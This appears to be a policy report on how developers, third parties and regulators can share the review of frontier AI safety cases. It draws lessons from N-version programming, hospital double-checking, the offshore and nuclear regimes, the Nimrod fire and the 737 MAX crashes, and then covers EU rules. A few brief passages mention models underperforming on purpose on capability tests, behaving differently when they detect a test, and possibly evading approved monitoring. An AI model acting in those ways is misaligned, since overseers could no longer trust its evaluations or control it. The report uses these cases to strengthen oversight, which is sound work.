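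Knight and Leveson offer two possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or ordinary testing may remove one-off mistakes and leave the shared ones. Both would matter for safety cases, because an outside reviewer usually sees a case after the developer has removed the flaws it could find. In the example with 20% invisible flaws, the third party finds half of all flaws but only about 21% of those the developer missed.

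A second program still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that a single program failed on about 702 of every million cases on average, while two programs chosen at random both failed on only about 13. If failures were independent, both would be expected to fail on about 0.4. So a second reviewer may be well worth having, even if assuming independence greatly exaggerates the benefit.

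The experiment used one small problem and student programmers, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it. Independence is also harder to test when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that versions fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. Testing whether reviewers of safety cases make independent errors is harder still, because the same reviewers cannot assess a million cases.

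The question matters more now that AI reviewers are cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of writing programs, so people are again experimenting with many versions of the same program. A developer could collect 50 reviews of a safety case just as cheaply, but if they came from copies of one model, like the 50 simulated experts in Barrett's experiment, they might be worth little more than one review.

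### When does a second argument add confidence?

Reviewers can also share a false assumption. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) examined safety cases with several "legs", or separate lines of argument for the same claim. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant used two legs to support a claim about its protection software.

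Each leg combines evidence with assumptions. One leg might rest on thousands of tests without a failure and on the assumption that the tests resemble real use. Another might rest on a mathematical proof that the software matches its specification and on the assumption that the specification describes what the engineers need.

For a single testing leg, let p be the chance that its assumption is false. Let α be the chance that the claim is false even though the assumption is true and the tests went well. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, so:

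doubt = α(1 − p) + p

If α and p are both 10%, doubt is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 19%, which leaves 81% confidence. For two such legs, let r be the chance that both assumptions are false. Then:

doubt = α(1 − r) + r

| Chance that both assumptions are false (r) | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10%: if one is false, so is the other | 81% |
| 5%: they tend to fail together | 85.5% |
| 1%: the same as under independence | 89.1% |
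| 0%: they never fail together | 90% |

When r is 10%, the extra leg adds nothing. A regulator that only reran the developer's 200 toxin questions would be close to this, because both results would depend on the same assumption about what the questions measure.

The 90% ceiling comes from another cautious choice, treating two sound legs as giving no more confidence than one. If the claim were certain whenever both legs were sound, confidence would reach 97.2% with independent assumptions. The truth presumably lies between these two cases.

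Combining a testing leg with a proof gives more confidence. If the proof's assumption also has a 10% chance of being false and the assumptions are independent, the claim can be false only when the proof's assumption is false and the testing leg is misleading. Doubt is then at most 0.10 × 0.19 = 1.9%, so confidence is at least 98.1%, compared with 81% from testing alone and 90% from the proof alone.

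In the model, this gain depends on whether the assumptions fail together, not on the difference in method. By the same reasoning, two proofs with independent assumptions would give 99% confidence, since doubt would be 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. Different methods still help in practice because two proofs about the same software would probably rely on the same specification.

Different methods don't guarantee independence either. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that if engineers found their tests unrealistic, they might reasonably doubt their specification too, because they may have misunderstood the system in general. They also cite research on measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists around the world overestimated the accuracy of their measurements, despite checking each other's work. Bloomfield and Littlewood call their theory tentative and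 admit that its quantities are very difficult to estimate.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models the same two kinds of leg in more detail. It allows for errors in the specification and in the "oracle", the standard that testers use to decide whether an output is correct. In one example, either leg alone leaves 12% doubt that the software fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and the two together leave 4.5%.

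In the model, an additional favourable result can also lower confidence. In one example, confidence starts at 80%. It rises to 96.6% if the software passes verification against its specification, or to 99.96% if it instead passes 10,006 tests. If it passes both, confidence is 96.7%, which is lower than with the tests alone.

This happens because nearly every program in the example has small imperfections. Verification against a correct specification would reject almost all of them, while verification against an incorrect one approves everything, so a pass is some evidence that the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright say that some of the numbers in the example look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice. Even so, the example is a reason to check the specification or test when a result looks too good. For instance, if three reviewers all find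 that a frontier model scores zero on basic chemistry questions, they should suspect a fault in the scoring software they share.

### Do people try less when someone else is checking?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, discusses the three mechanisms he proposed:

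- **Common-mode error:** An extra component can disable the whole system. Another aircraft engine provides spare power, but it is also another engine that could catch fire. With guards, the danger is that one of them is working for the terrorists.
- **Social shirking:** People do less when they believe that others will do the job.
- **Overcompensation:** People take greater risks because the extra protection makes them feel safe.

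Common-mode error, shirking and overcompensation could all affect joint verification. Each evaluator with access to a model's weights gives thieves another place to steal them from, which is a kind of common-mode error. Shirking would produce the 37.8% in the example. Overcompensation could lead a developer to release a riskier model because two outside bodies had checked it.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a facility that keeps hiring guards until security reaches a target. Without Sagan's mechanisms, security reached the target. When the model included infiltrators and the facility's ability to supervise guards stayed fixed, security rose, then fell before reaching the target. The facility responded by hiring more guards, which led to more infiltration, until the money ran out. Shirking by guards wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation alone didn't cause a backfire,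 but it left the facility more vulnerable to one.

A simulation can show that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not how often real organisations behave this way. Other specialists disagreed about how far the argument applies. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) thought that redundancy, as Sagan discussed it, had little relevance to nuclear security. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed with Sagan that guards affect each other's performance and thought the issue arises in almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety-critical task. In *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) concluded that redundancy generally reduces the chance of failure, although backups rarely fail independently.

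Ghaffarzadegan says psychologists have documented shirking well and call it the "bystander effect". But a reviewer who signs a report has more reason to make an effort than a passer-by who sees an accident. Evidence from hospitals is closer to the reviewer's situation because nurses have a professional duty to check each other's work.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) covers 5,140 doses that 298 nurses gave to 1,523 patients in a children's hospital. Observers recorded whether and how another nurse checked each dose. A separate reviewer, who did not know which doses had been double-checked, compared the observations with patients' records to identify errors.

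The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses carried out an independent check on only 36 of these (1%). For another 3,296 (92.5%), the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

Westbrook and colleagues found no clear benefit from the required checks. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the result does not prove that the checks were useless. The checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

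Checks that nurses chose to do were more promising. Of the 1,577 doses that did not require a double-check, 416 received one, and the odds of an error in those doses were 0.71 times the odds in the rest (interval 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses may check more carefully when they have a specific doubt. But the study did not assign checks at random, so the nurses who asked for them may have been more careful anyway.

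This study shows that an organisation can achieve over 90% compliance with a double-checking rule and still have almost no independent checks. Similarly, a company could obtain three signatures on a safety case when two of the signatories have read only the developer's summary. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show that they work better than primed ones, although it is sometimes cited as evidence of this. It also did not measure effort, so it does not show whether nurses made less effort.

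Other hospital research is inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found only 13 relevant studies, three of them randomised. According to *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, the review concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. That article's own intensive care data suggest that double-checking reduced the risk of missed doses by 30%.

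### Why more checkers might still be worth having

A developer that expects outside scrutiny may work harder. Anthropic caught two of its own oversights while preparing material for METR. These are only anecdotes, though, and there seem to be no studies comparing safety cases written with and without the prospect of outside review.

If scrutiny raised the developer's detection rate from 70% to 80% and the two outsiders kept their rates of 50% and 30%, the share of flaws that all three miss would fall from 10.5% to 7%, assuming they detect flaws independently. If the developer reached 80% but the outsiders relaxed and their rates fell to 30% and 10%, they would miss 12.6%. If the developer relaxed and its rate fell to 40% while the outsiders kept their original rates, they would miss 21%. The developer's reaction matters most here because its detection rate starts highest and so has the furthest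 to fall.

Reviewers with different training also notice different things. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulated hospital room with deliberate mistakes, where staff spotted or avoided a median of six out of eight problems. Physicians were more likely to identify a documented allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were more diligent about expiry dates. Method matters too. METR found different kinds of problem by reading risk reports than by attacking monitoring systems.

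Specialisation can matter more than average skill. Suppose there are three equally common types of flaw, and each of three reviewers specialises in a different type, finding 90% of those flaws and 20% of the others. Each reviewer finds about 43% of all flaws. Because one specialist and two weaker reviewers check for each type, together they miss 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4% of flaws. Three generalists who each found 43% of every type would together miss about 18%. These figures assume that the reviewers' misses are independent within each type.

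### How to get more from several reviewers

These results suggest that reviewers should form their own judgments before comparing them. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that a second nurse check a dose against the original order before seeing the first nurse's check. The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommended the same sequence for identifying pathways to harm. A reviewer could extend it to the evidence by starting with a description of the system and the raw test results, then writing down what evidence would be reassuring before reading the developer's argument. If there are two outside reviewers, each should submit its findings before talking to the other.

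This takes longer, and some early objections will rest on simple misunderstandings. The developer can reduce these by answering factual questions from the start without defending its conclusions.

Separate lists also help estimate the total number of flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws, of which the third party finds 50 and the regulator finds 30. If their misses are independent, about 15 flaws will appear on both lists, and 50 × 30 / 15 gives the correct total of 100. But if neither can detect 20 of the flaws, and their misses among the other 80 are independent, the overlap rises to about 18.75 and the estimate falls to 80. It leaves out the 20 flaws that neither can detect, so a low estimate is no evidence against a shared blind spot.

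Reviewers need different methods and data so that they are less likely to miss the same problems. In the toxin case, a third party could write new questions, and the regulator could commission a larger trial with volunteers. Each reviewer should also list the assumptions behind its work. Any assumption on every list, such as that the developer supplied the right version of the model, should be checked separately.

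Someone should also be responsible for each type of flaw. One possible division for the toxin case is:

| Type of flaw | Owner | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|
| The sub-claims do not support the top claim | Third party | Looks for other ways in which the model could help |
| The model held back on the questions | Third-party laboratory | Trains a copy to do its best |
| Someone scored the answers wrongly | State assessment body | Marks the original answers again |
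| Customers get a different system from the one tested | Regulator | Compares the tested version with the released product |
| The developer left out an unfavourable result | Regulator | Demands the full list of tests |

The owner has to report what it checked and what it could not. This makes it harder for reviewers to assume that someone else did the work. It also exposes gaps before approval, such as the sections of Anthropic's February risk report that METR did not review. Other reviewers should still be free to look for any flaw, because an owner can be wrong. The voting or veto rule determines how their objections affect approval.

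An organisation can measure how well its reviewers find flaws by planting some in a safety case. Someone outside the review might change a test score, remove a necessary side claim or replace a sound experiment with one that measures the wrong ability. The reviewers would know that the case might contain planted flaws, but not where or how many. The organisation would have to reveal and remove every planted flaw before anyone decided whether to approve the real system.

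If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, the best estimate of its detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. A precise estimate would require several exercises. These could also reveal changes in effort, especially if the reviewers didn't know which cases contained planted flaws.

Planted flaws can reveal blind spots that comparing reviewers' lists for overlap cannot. If all three reviewers miss the same four of the 20, the organiser knows they share a weakness and can look for what those four have in common. AI researchers used a similar test in the blind game where teams searched a model for a hidden objective. There seem to be no published results for safety cases with planted flaws.

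The method works only if planted flaws are about as hard to find as real ones. A wrong number in a table is easy to plant but also fairly easy to find. A convincing experiment based on a false theory of how models behave is difficult to design. The organiser may also share the reviewers' blind spots and never think to plant a flaw they would all miss. Engineers from nuclear power or aviation could help by planting flaws that people who work on AI would not think of.

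## How have other industries shared the checking, and where did it fail?

Companies that run oil platforms, nuclear plants and aircraft have shared the checking of safety arguments with regulators and outside experts for decades. Two British regimes, for offshore installations and nuclear sites, are still in use. The other two cases here involve aircraft that flew with a fatal flaw even though several organisations had helped check them. An RAF Nimrod caught fire in 2006, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

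| | Offshore installations | Nuclear sites | RAF Nimrod | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the case | The operator or owner | The company that holds the site licence | BAE Systems, the manufacturer, then a project team at the Ministry of Defence | Boeing |
| Who challenges it | The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | The company's own independent assessors and safety committee, then the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) | QinetiQ, as independent adviser | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing employees acting for it |
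| Who tests the evidence | An independent verifier, for safety-critical equipment | The company, with inspections by ONR | Nobody checked BAE's work properly | Boeing, with limited FAA involvement |
| Who decides | HSE, since 2015 jointly with a government minister | ONR | The project team | The FAA |
| Who pays | The operator or owner, which also pays fees to HSE | The company, which also pays most of ONR's costs | The Ministry of Defence | Boeing pays its own staff, including those acting for the FAA |

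American certification requires a manufacturer to show that its design meets the FAA's rules. Boeing also had to assess what would happen if a system failed. It did not write a safety case in the British sense, but these assessments served much of the same purpose.

### Offshore installations

On 6 July 1988, gas leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, believed the disaster began when night staff tried to restart a pump without knowing that someone had removed a safety valve, according to a speech in Hansard (1990), the record of British parliamentary debates.

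At the time, the UK's energy department oversaw both oil production and safety, which some saw as a conflict of interest. Cullen made 106 recommendations. Energy Voice suggests the most important may have been to give responsibility for safety to HSE, which had no interest in how much oil the companies produced. Cullen also wanted a safety case for every installation. According to Hansard, when the government presented his findings in November 1990, it said each case should cover the company's safety management, its control of major hazards, a temporary refuge for the crew and their means of escape. A new installation should not start work until the regulator had accepted its case.

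The rules came into force in 1993. The duty holder, who is the operator of a production platform or the owner of a drilling rig, writes the case. It must notify HSE of a new platform early in the design, when changes are still cheap, and submit the full case later. Oil and Gas UK Environmental Legislation's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case* gives the deadline as at least three months before the installation starts operating. HSE's specialists judge whether the duty holder manages safety adequately and has reduced the risk of a major accident as far as is reasonably practicable. Operating without an accepted case is an offence.

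*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* made HSE and the Secretary of State joint decision-makers, after an EU directive extended the regime to cover serious environmental damage. In practice, this gave the energy ministry a role again in approving installations, though HSE still handles safety.

The duty holder must also arrange a second check, which covers the equipment that prevents a major accident or limits the damage, such as emergency shutdown valves. HSE explains that the duty holder identifies this equipment and an independent competent person, usually called the verifier, must confirm that it is suitable and remains so for the life of the installation. HSE examines the whole argument, while the verifier focuses on the equipment and continues to check it after HSE has accepted the case.

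The verifier has no duties under the regulations, according to the enforcement guidance in HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*. The duty holder must make sure the verification scheme works, and HSE can inspect the verifier's work when it inspects the duty holder. This stops the duty holder from blaming the verifier for a bad valve. But the duty holder also hires the verifier, and checkers paid by the companies they check have a reason to be lenient, as credit ratings and pollution audits have shown.

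HSE's early evaluation of whether the regime worked, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), reports "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk". This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it consists of companies' calculations of their own risk in a limited number of safety cases, not accident counts.

HSE also commissioned researchers at Aberdeen University to interview managers at 21 companies. Managers at nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. At ten of the other 12, managers said Cullen's report had been the main influence. Managers generally thought the changes would reduce accidents in the long run, but they could not separate the effect of safety cases from everything else that had happened since Piper Alpha. For example, a 1989 law already required companies to install emergency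 valves on pipelines. Complying with the safety case regulations cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

Later evidence is not much stronger. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, claimed that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop HSE's offshore regime, objected in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she gave no source and that the published North Sea data did not support her claim. But the data he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the regime began, so they cannot show whether it reduced accidents.

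Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that there have been few rigorous studies. Major accidents are too rare for meaningful statistics, and a platform with few minor injuries may still be at risk of an explosion. The main study he cites, a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, found good support for the idea that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards, partly because some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Opinions differed on whether safety cases improved safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. These findings are evidence that writing a safety case can be useful to a company, but they do not show how many accidents the regulator's review prevents.

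### Nuclear sites

A British nuclear site has more layers of checking inside the company. The company that holds the site licence (the licensee) writes the safety case, and people who did not work on the case then assess it independently. These assessors may be the licensee's employees, but they should not report to the managers who want the project to go ahead.

The licensee must also have a nuclear safety committee and refer safety matters to it for advice. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* lists this requirement, Licence Condition 13, among those that underpin independent challenge. The committee needs at least one member from outside the licensee's operations. It cannot veto a proposal, but a licensee that intends to reject its advice must tell ONR why.

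ONR expects the committee to take a broad, independent view of nuclear safety across the organisation. This could reveal a problem that no single safety case would show, such as several projects that all depend on the same overworked team. But ONR warns its inspectors that a licensee can meet the licence condition without an effective committee. An inspector can easily confirm that the committee met and kept minutes, but it is harder to tell whether its members asked difficult questions.

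*The UK Nuclear Industry Good Practice Guide to Independent Oversight* (2024), from the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum, is the companies' own advice on how to do this well. ONR tells inspectors to encourage its use. The companies know what works in practice, but they also have an interest in a standard they can meet comfortably.

ONR then decides. It has been a separate body since 2014, as the UK government's *Office for Nuclear Regulation post implementation review 2022* explains. ONR examines samples of the licensee's work instead of redoing all of it, so it relies on the internal checks being genuine. It has several kinds of permission, two of which are especially relevant here:

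- **Consent** allows a particular step, such as restarting a reactor after a long shutdown. The licensee has to satisfy ONR that the step is safe and that the necessary procedures are in place.
- **Approval** freezes an arrangement, such as the operating rules for a reactor. The licensee commits an offence if it changes the arrangement without ONR's agreement.

Serious reactor accidents are so rare that it is even harder to show that this regime has prevented accidents than it is offshore. Suppose, with invented figures, that the regime halves each reactor's yearly chance of a major accident, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Fifteen reactors running for 50 years would have about a 93% chance of avoiding a major accident without the regime and 96% with it. Someone who was 50% sure that the regime worked would be only about 51% sure after 50 years without a major accident.

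The British government is now trying to simplify the system. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended reforms across civil and defence nuclear regulation. ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* announces changes meant to remove duplication and reduce the time and effort approval takes. To remove duplication safely, regulators need records of which check caught which flaw.

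### Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that entered service with the RAF in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and touched a duct that carried very hot air through the lower fuselage. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no fire suppression system.

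The Nimrod's fire risk came from design decisions that manufacturers made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. New regulations in 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. The Ministry of Defence therefore had a finished safety case when the aircraft caught fire.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009) presents the findings of Charles Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft. Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

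Three organisations had a part in the case:

- **BAE Systems**, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, in which it was supposed to identify and assess the hazards. It left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hot duct, which it had listed as Hazard H73, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open.
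- **QinetiQ**, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It never clarified what its role was, and it sent someone who was poorly briefed to the critical handover meeting. It then signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports.
- **The Ministry of Defence's project team** was the customer. It put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without enough supervision, failed to read BAE's reports carefully and signed them off. It then had to deal with the hazards that BAE had left open, and wrongly classified H73 as "Tolerable".

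Each organisation could believe that another had done the difficult part. The project team had paid the manufacturer to write the case and had an independent company to advise on it. QinetiQ's representative heard BAE present the work as complete. BAE was giving its reports to a customer that was supposed to read them. The Review concludes that the project team had "outsourced its thinking" and that BAE's presentation gave both the team and QinetiQ a false sense of security.

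All three organisations also tended to assume that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. This was a poor assumption because the aircraft were getting old and the RAF had been using them much more heavily since the late 1990s. In November 2004, a section of the hot-air ducting ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. According to the Review, this should have alerted them to the danger.

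In his 2017 speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that none of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base, who knew the aircraft best, had helped write its safety case, and that very few knew it existed. BAE had charged several hundred thousand pounds for its work, and the final sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation.

Haddon-Cave also described the case as "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer. That is a simplification, because the project team did the final phase itself. Bringing the work in-house would not have been enough, since the project team saw that BAE had labelled H73 "Open" and still accepted the risk.

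*The Nimrod Review* also blamed conditions at the ministry. After a 1998 defence review, the part of the ministry that looked after aircraft in service had to cut its costs by 20% in five years. The Review describes how financial targets distracted staff from safety, even though a team had warned in 1998 about low staffing and declining experience. A project team under this pressure has good reason to welcome a report that appears finished.

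The two companies said little in public at first. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes BAE as saying that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident. QinetiQ said it needed time to study the report and would seek to learn from it. Most of the wreckage did disappear, but the criticism of the safety case does not depend on exactly how the fuel escaped, because BAE had left the hazard open and QinetiQ had not read the reports.

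Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, bring them in-house and give front-line crews a major role in writing them. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He thought auditors checked the process of writing a case more than its contents. He pointed out that Lord Cullen had heard the same complaint several years before the Nimrod fire, when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness in that investigation said auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

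### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines differ in size and position from those of earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with older versions. In certain conditions, this software automatically pushed the nose down.

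Every 737 MAX had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but Boeing designed MCAS to use only one. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots could not counteract it, and 346 people died in the two crashes. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), relying on a single sensor went against long-established engineering principles and an FAA requirement.

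The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017, but Boeing employees had done much of the work. Under an arrangement called organization designation authorization, the FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer check designs on its behalf while the manufacturer continues to pay them. This makes sense because the FAA can't employ experts on every part of every aircraft, and a manufacturer's engineers know its designs best. But it also means that the careers of the people checking a design depend on the company that wants it approved.

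After the crashes, the FAA set up a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and aviation authorities in other countries, including Australia, Brazil, Canada and China. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, made 12 recommendations in its October 2019 report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*.

AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel found the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved in its certification, to judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. This is a basic weakness of delegation, because a regulator must know which systems are new or dangerous to decide which to examine itself, and it learns much of this from the manufacturer. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that Boeing had not adequately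 briefed regulators about the system.

Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts* reports the panel's finding that the FAA assigned too few specialists to the new design. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on employees acting for the FAA.

Knowledge of MCAS was fragmented partly because the system changed during development. Boeing first intended it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where its adjustments to the tail surface that controls the nose could be about four times as large. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this change. Reviewers who had assessed the first version could not know that their conclusions were out of date. AviationPros' *International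 Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes the result as Boeing "effectively auditing its own design".

The House transportation committee was harsher. In September 2020, its majority staff published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

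One of those assumptions, found in federal guidelines, was that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS within four seconds. According to ASIS International, the congressional report found that a Boeing test pilot had described such an event as "catastrophic" in an internal test and that Boeing concealed this from the FAA. The report also found several cases where Boeing employees with delegated authority did not pass on important safety information.

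FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts and sided with Boeing on some design issues, according to the House report covered in Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. More FAA specialists would therefore have helped only if managers had listened to them.

The congressional report came from the staff of one party, but the international panel, which included FAA representatives, had already reached similar conclusions about Boeing's disclosures and the FAA's weak involvement. When Boeing redesigned the system, the FAA set up a separate board of independent experts in aircraft safety and flight testing to evaluate it.

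### What carries over to AI

The fire risk on the Nimrod was obvious without advanced science, because there was fuel near a duct at 400°C. Anyone who read BAE's reports could also have counted the open hazards. The weakness of relying on one sensor was just as obvious to anyone who knew that MCAS did so. These checks failed because people did not read documents, disclose problems or pass on what they knew. AI developers, assessors and regulators could fail in the same ways.

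Some remedies carry over easily to AI. A developer could be required to list the most serious unresolved defeaters on the first page of its safety case. Google DeepMind did better than BAE here, because its scheming case named ten unresolved doubts. Reviewers could also be required to state which documents they had read before signing, which would have made QinetiQ disclose that it had read none of BAE's reports.

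The 737 MAX is a warning for governments that have few AI specialists and may want to rely on a developer's safety staff. Those employees need protection if they are to report what their managers would rather keep quiet. Outside evaluators such as METR's team at Anthropic are not on the developer's payroll, which removes one source of pressure, but they still need a way to learn about important changes without waiting for the company to tell them. Records of code changes and new permissions for AI agents would help, because engineers create them for their own use and not to persuade a reviewer.

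Engineers who work with AI agents every day are in a similar position to the Nimrod's ground crews. They may know that staff routinely approve an agent's actions without reading them, even if the safety case describes careful human review. Someone should ask them before the safety case is approved.

Other parts of these regimes depend on conditions that AI lacks. Engineers can calculate from a design how hot a duct will get, and they know at what temperature fuel ignites. Nobody can yet calculate from a model's weights whether it could help someone make a toxin, so developers test the model to find out. An offshore verifier can compare a valve with an agreed standard, but AI safeguards often have no such standard. Inspecting a duct also doesn't change how hot it gets, but a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

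Engineers also have decades of records of how often valves, pumps and pipes fail, but a frontier model may have been in use for only a few months when its successor arrives. Even a long record can mislead, as the Nimrod's did, if the system or its use has changed.

The speed of change is also a problem. An oil platform operates for decades, so a three-month review takes up little of that time. DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for about four months, so a review of that length would have left only about one month to use the result. A regulator could demand slower releases, or it could start its review earlier, as HSE does by requiring notice of a new platform at the design stage.

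An AI regulator could also save time by adapting the two kinds of nuclear permission. It could spend months examining a developer's monitoring, access controls and testing methods, and forbid changes to them without its agreement. When a new model was ready, the regulator would only have to decide whether the approved safeguards were still adequate for it. This would work best for a model that closely resembled the previous one. If tests showed that the new model could evade the approved monitoring, the regulator would have to repeat the full examination.

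## What do governments now require and test before release?

As of December 2026, the EU, the US, the UK and China all let developers release a frontier model without an approved safety case. The EU comes closest to requiring one, because developers there must explain in writing why a model's risks are acceptable. China requires approval before a chatbot goes public, but its officials mostly look for forbidden content. The American and British governments test some models before release if the developer agrees. However, in June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

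### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

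The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice. Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, though companies can also show this by other means. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, the developer sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and justifies the decision to release. The developer has to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, how much margin for error it allowed, and what would invalidate the justification. This covers much of what a safety case does, and DeepMind's scheming case lacked the last item. But the Code doesn't require the developer to set out claims, sub-claims and the reasoning that connects them, so officials may have to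 piece the argument together themselves.

Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it started looking for a qualified evaluator early enough and couldn't find one, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions are sensible, since there are few good evaluators and little point in repeating the same tests on nearly identical models. But the developer is the first to judge whether an exception applies, and if it compares each new model only with the previous one, small increases in capability could add up without any outsider testing the result.

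It is hard for the AI Office to review a model before release because the Model Report is due when the model goes on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report on that date and the full one up to 15 business days later, so the AI Office may not see the complete argument until three weeks after the public gets the model. The developer also doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release it.

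The Commission's powers apply mainly after release. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give developers good reason to take the Model Report seriously, but recalling a model that millions of people already use is a much harder decision than blocking its release.

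### Voluntary testing in the United States

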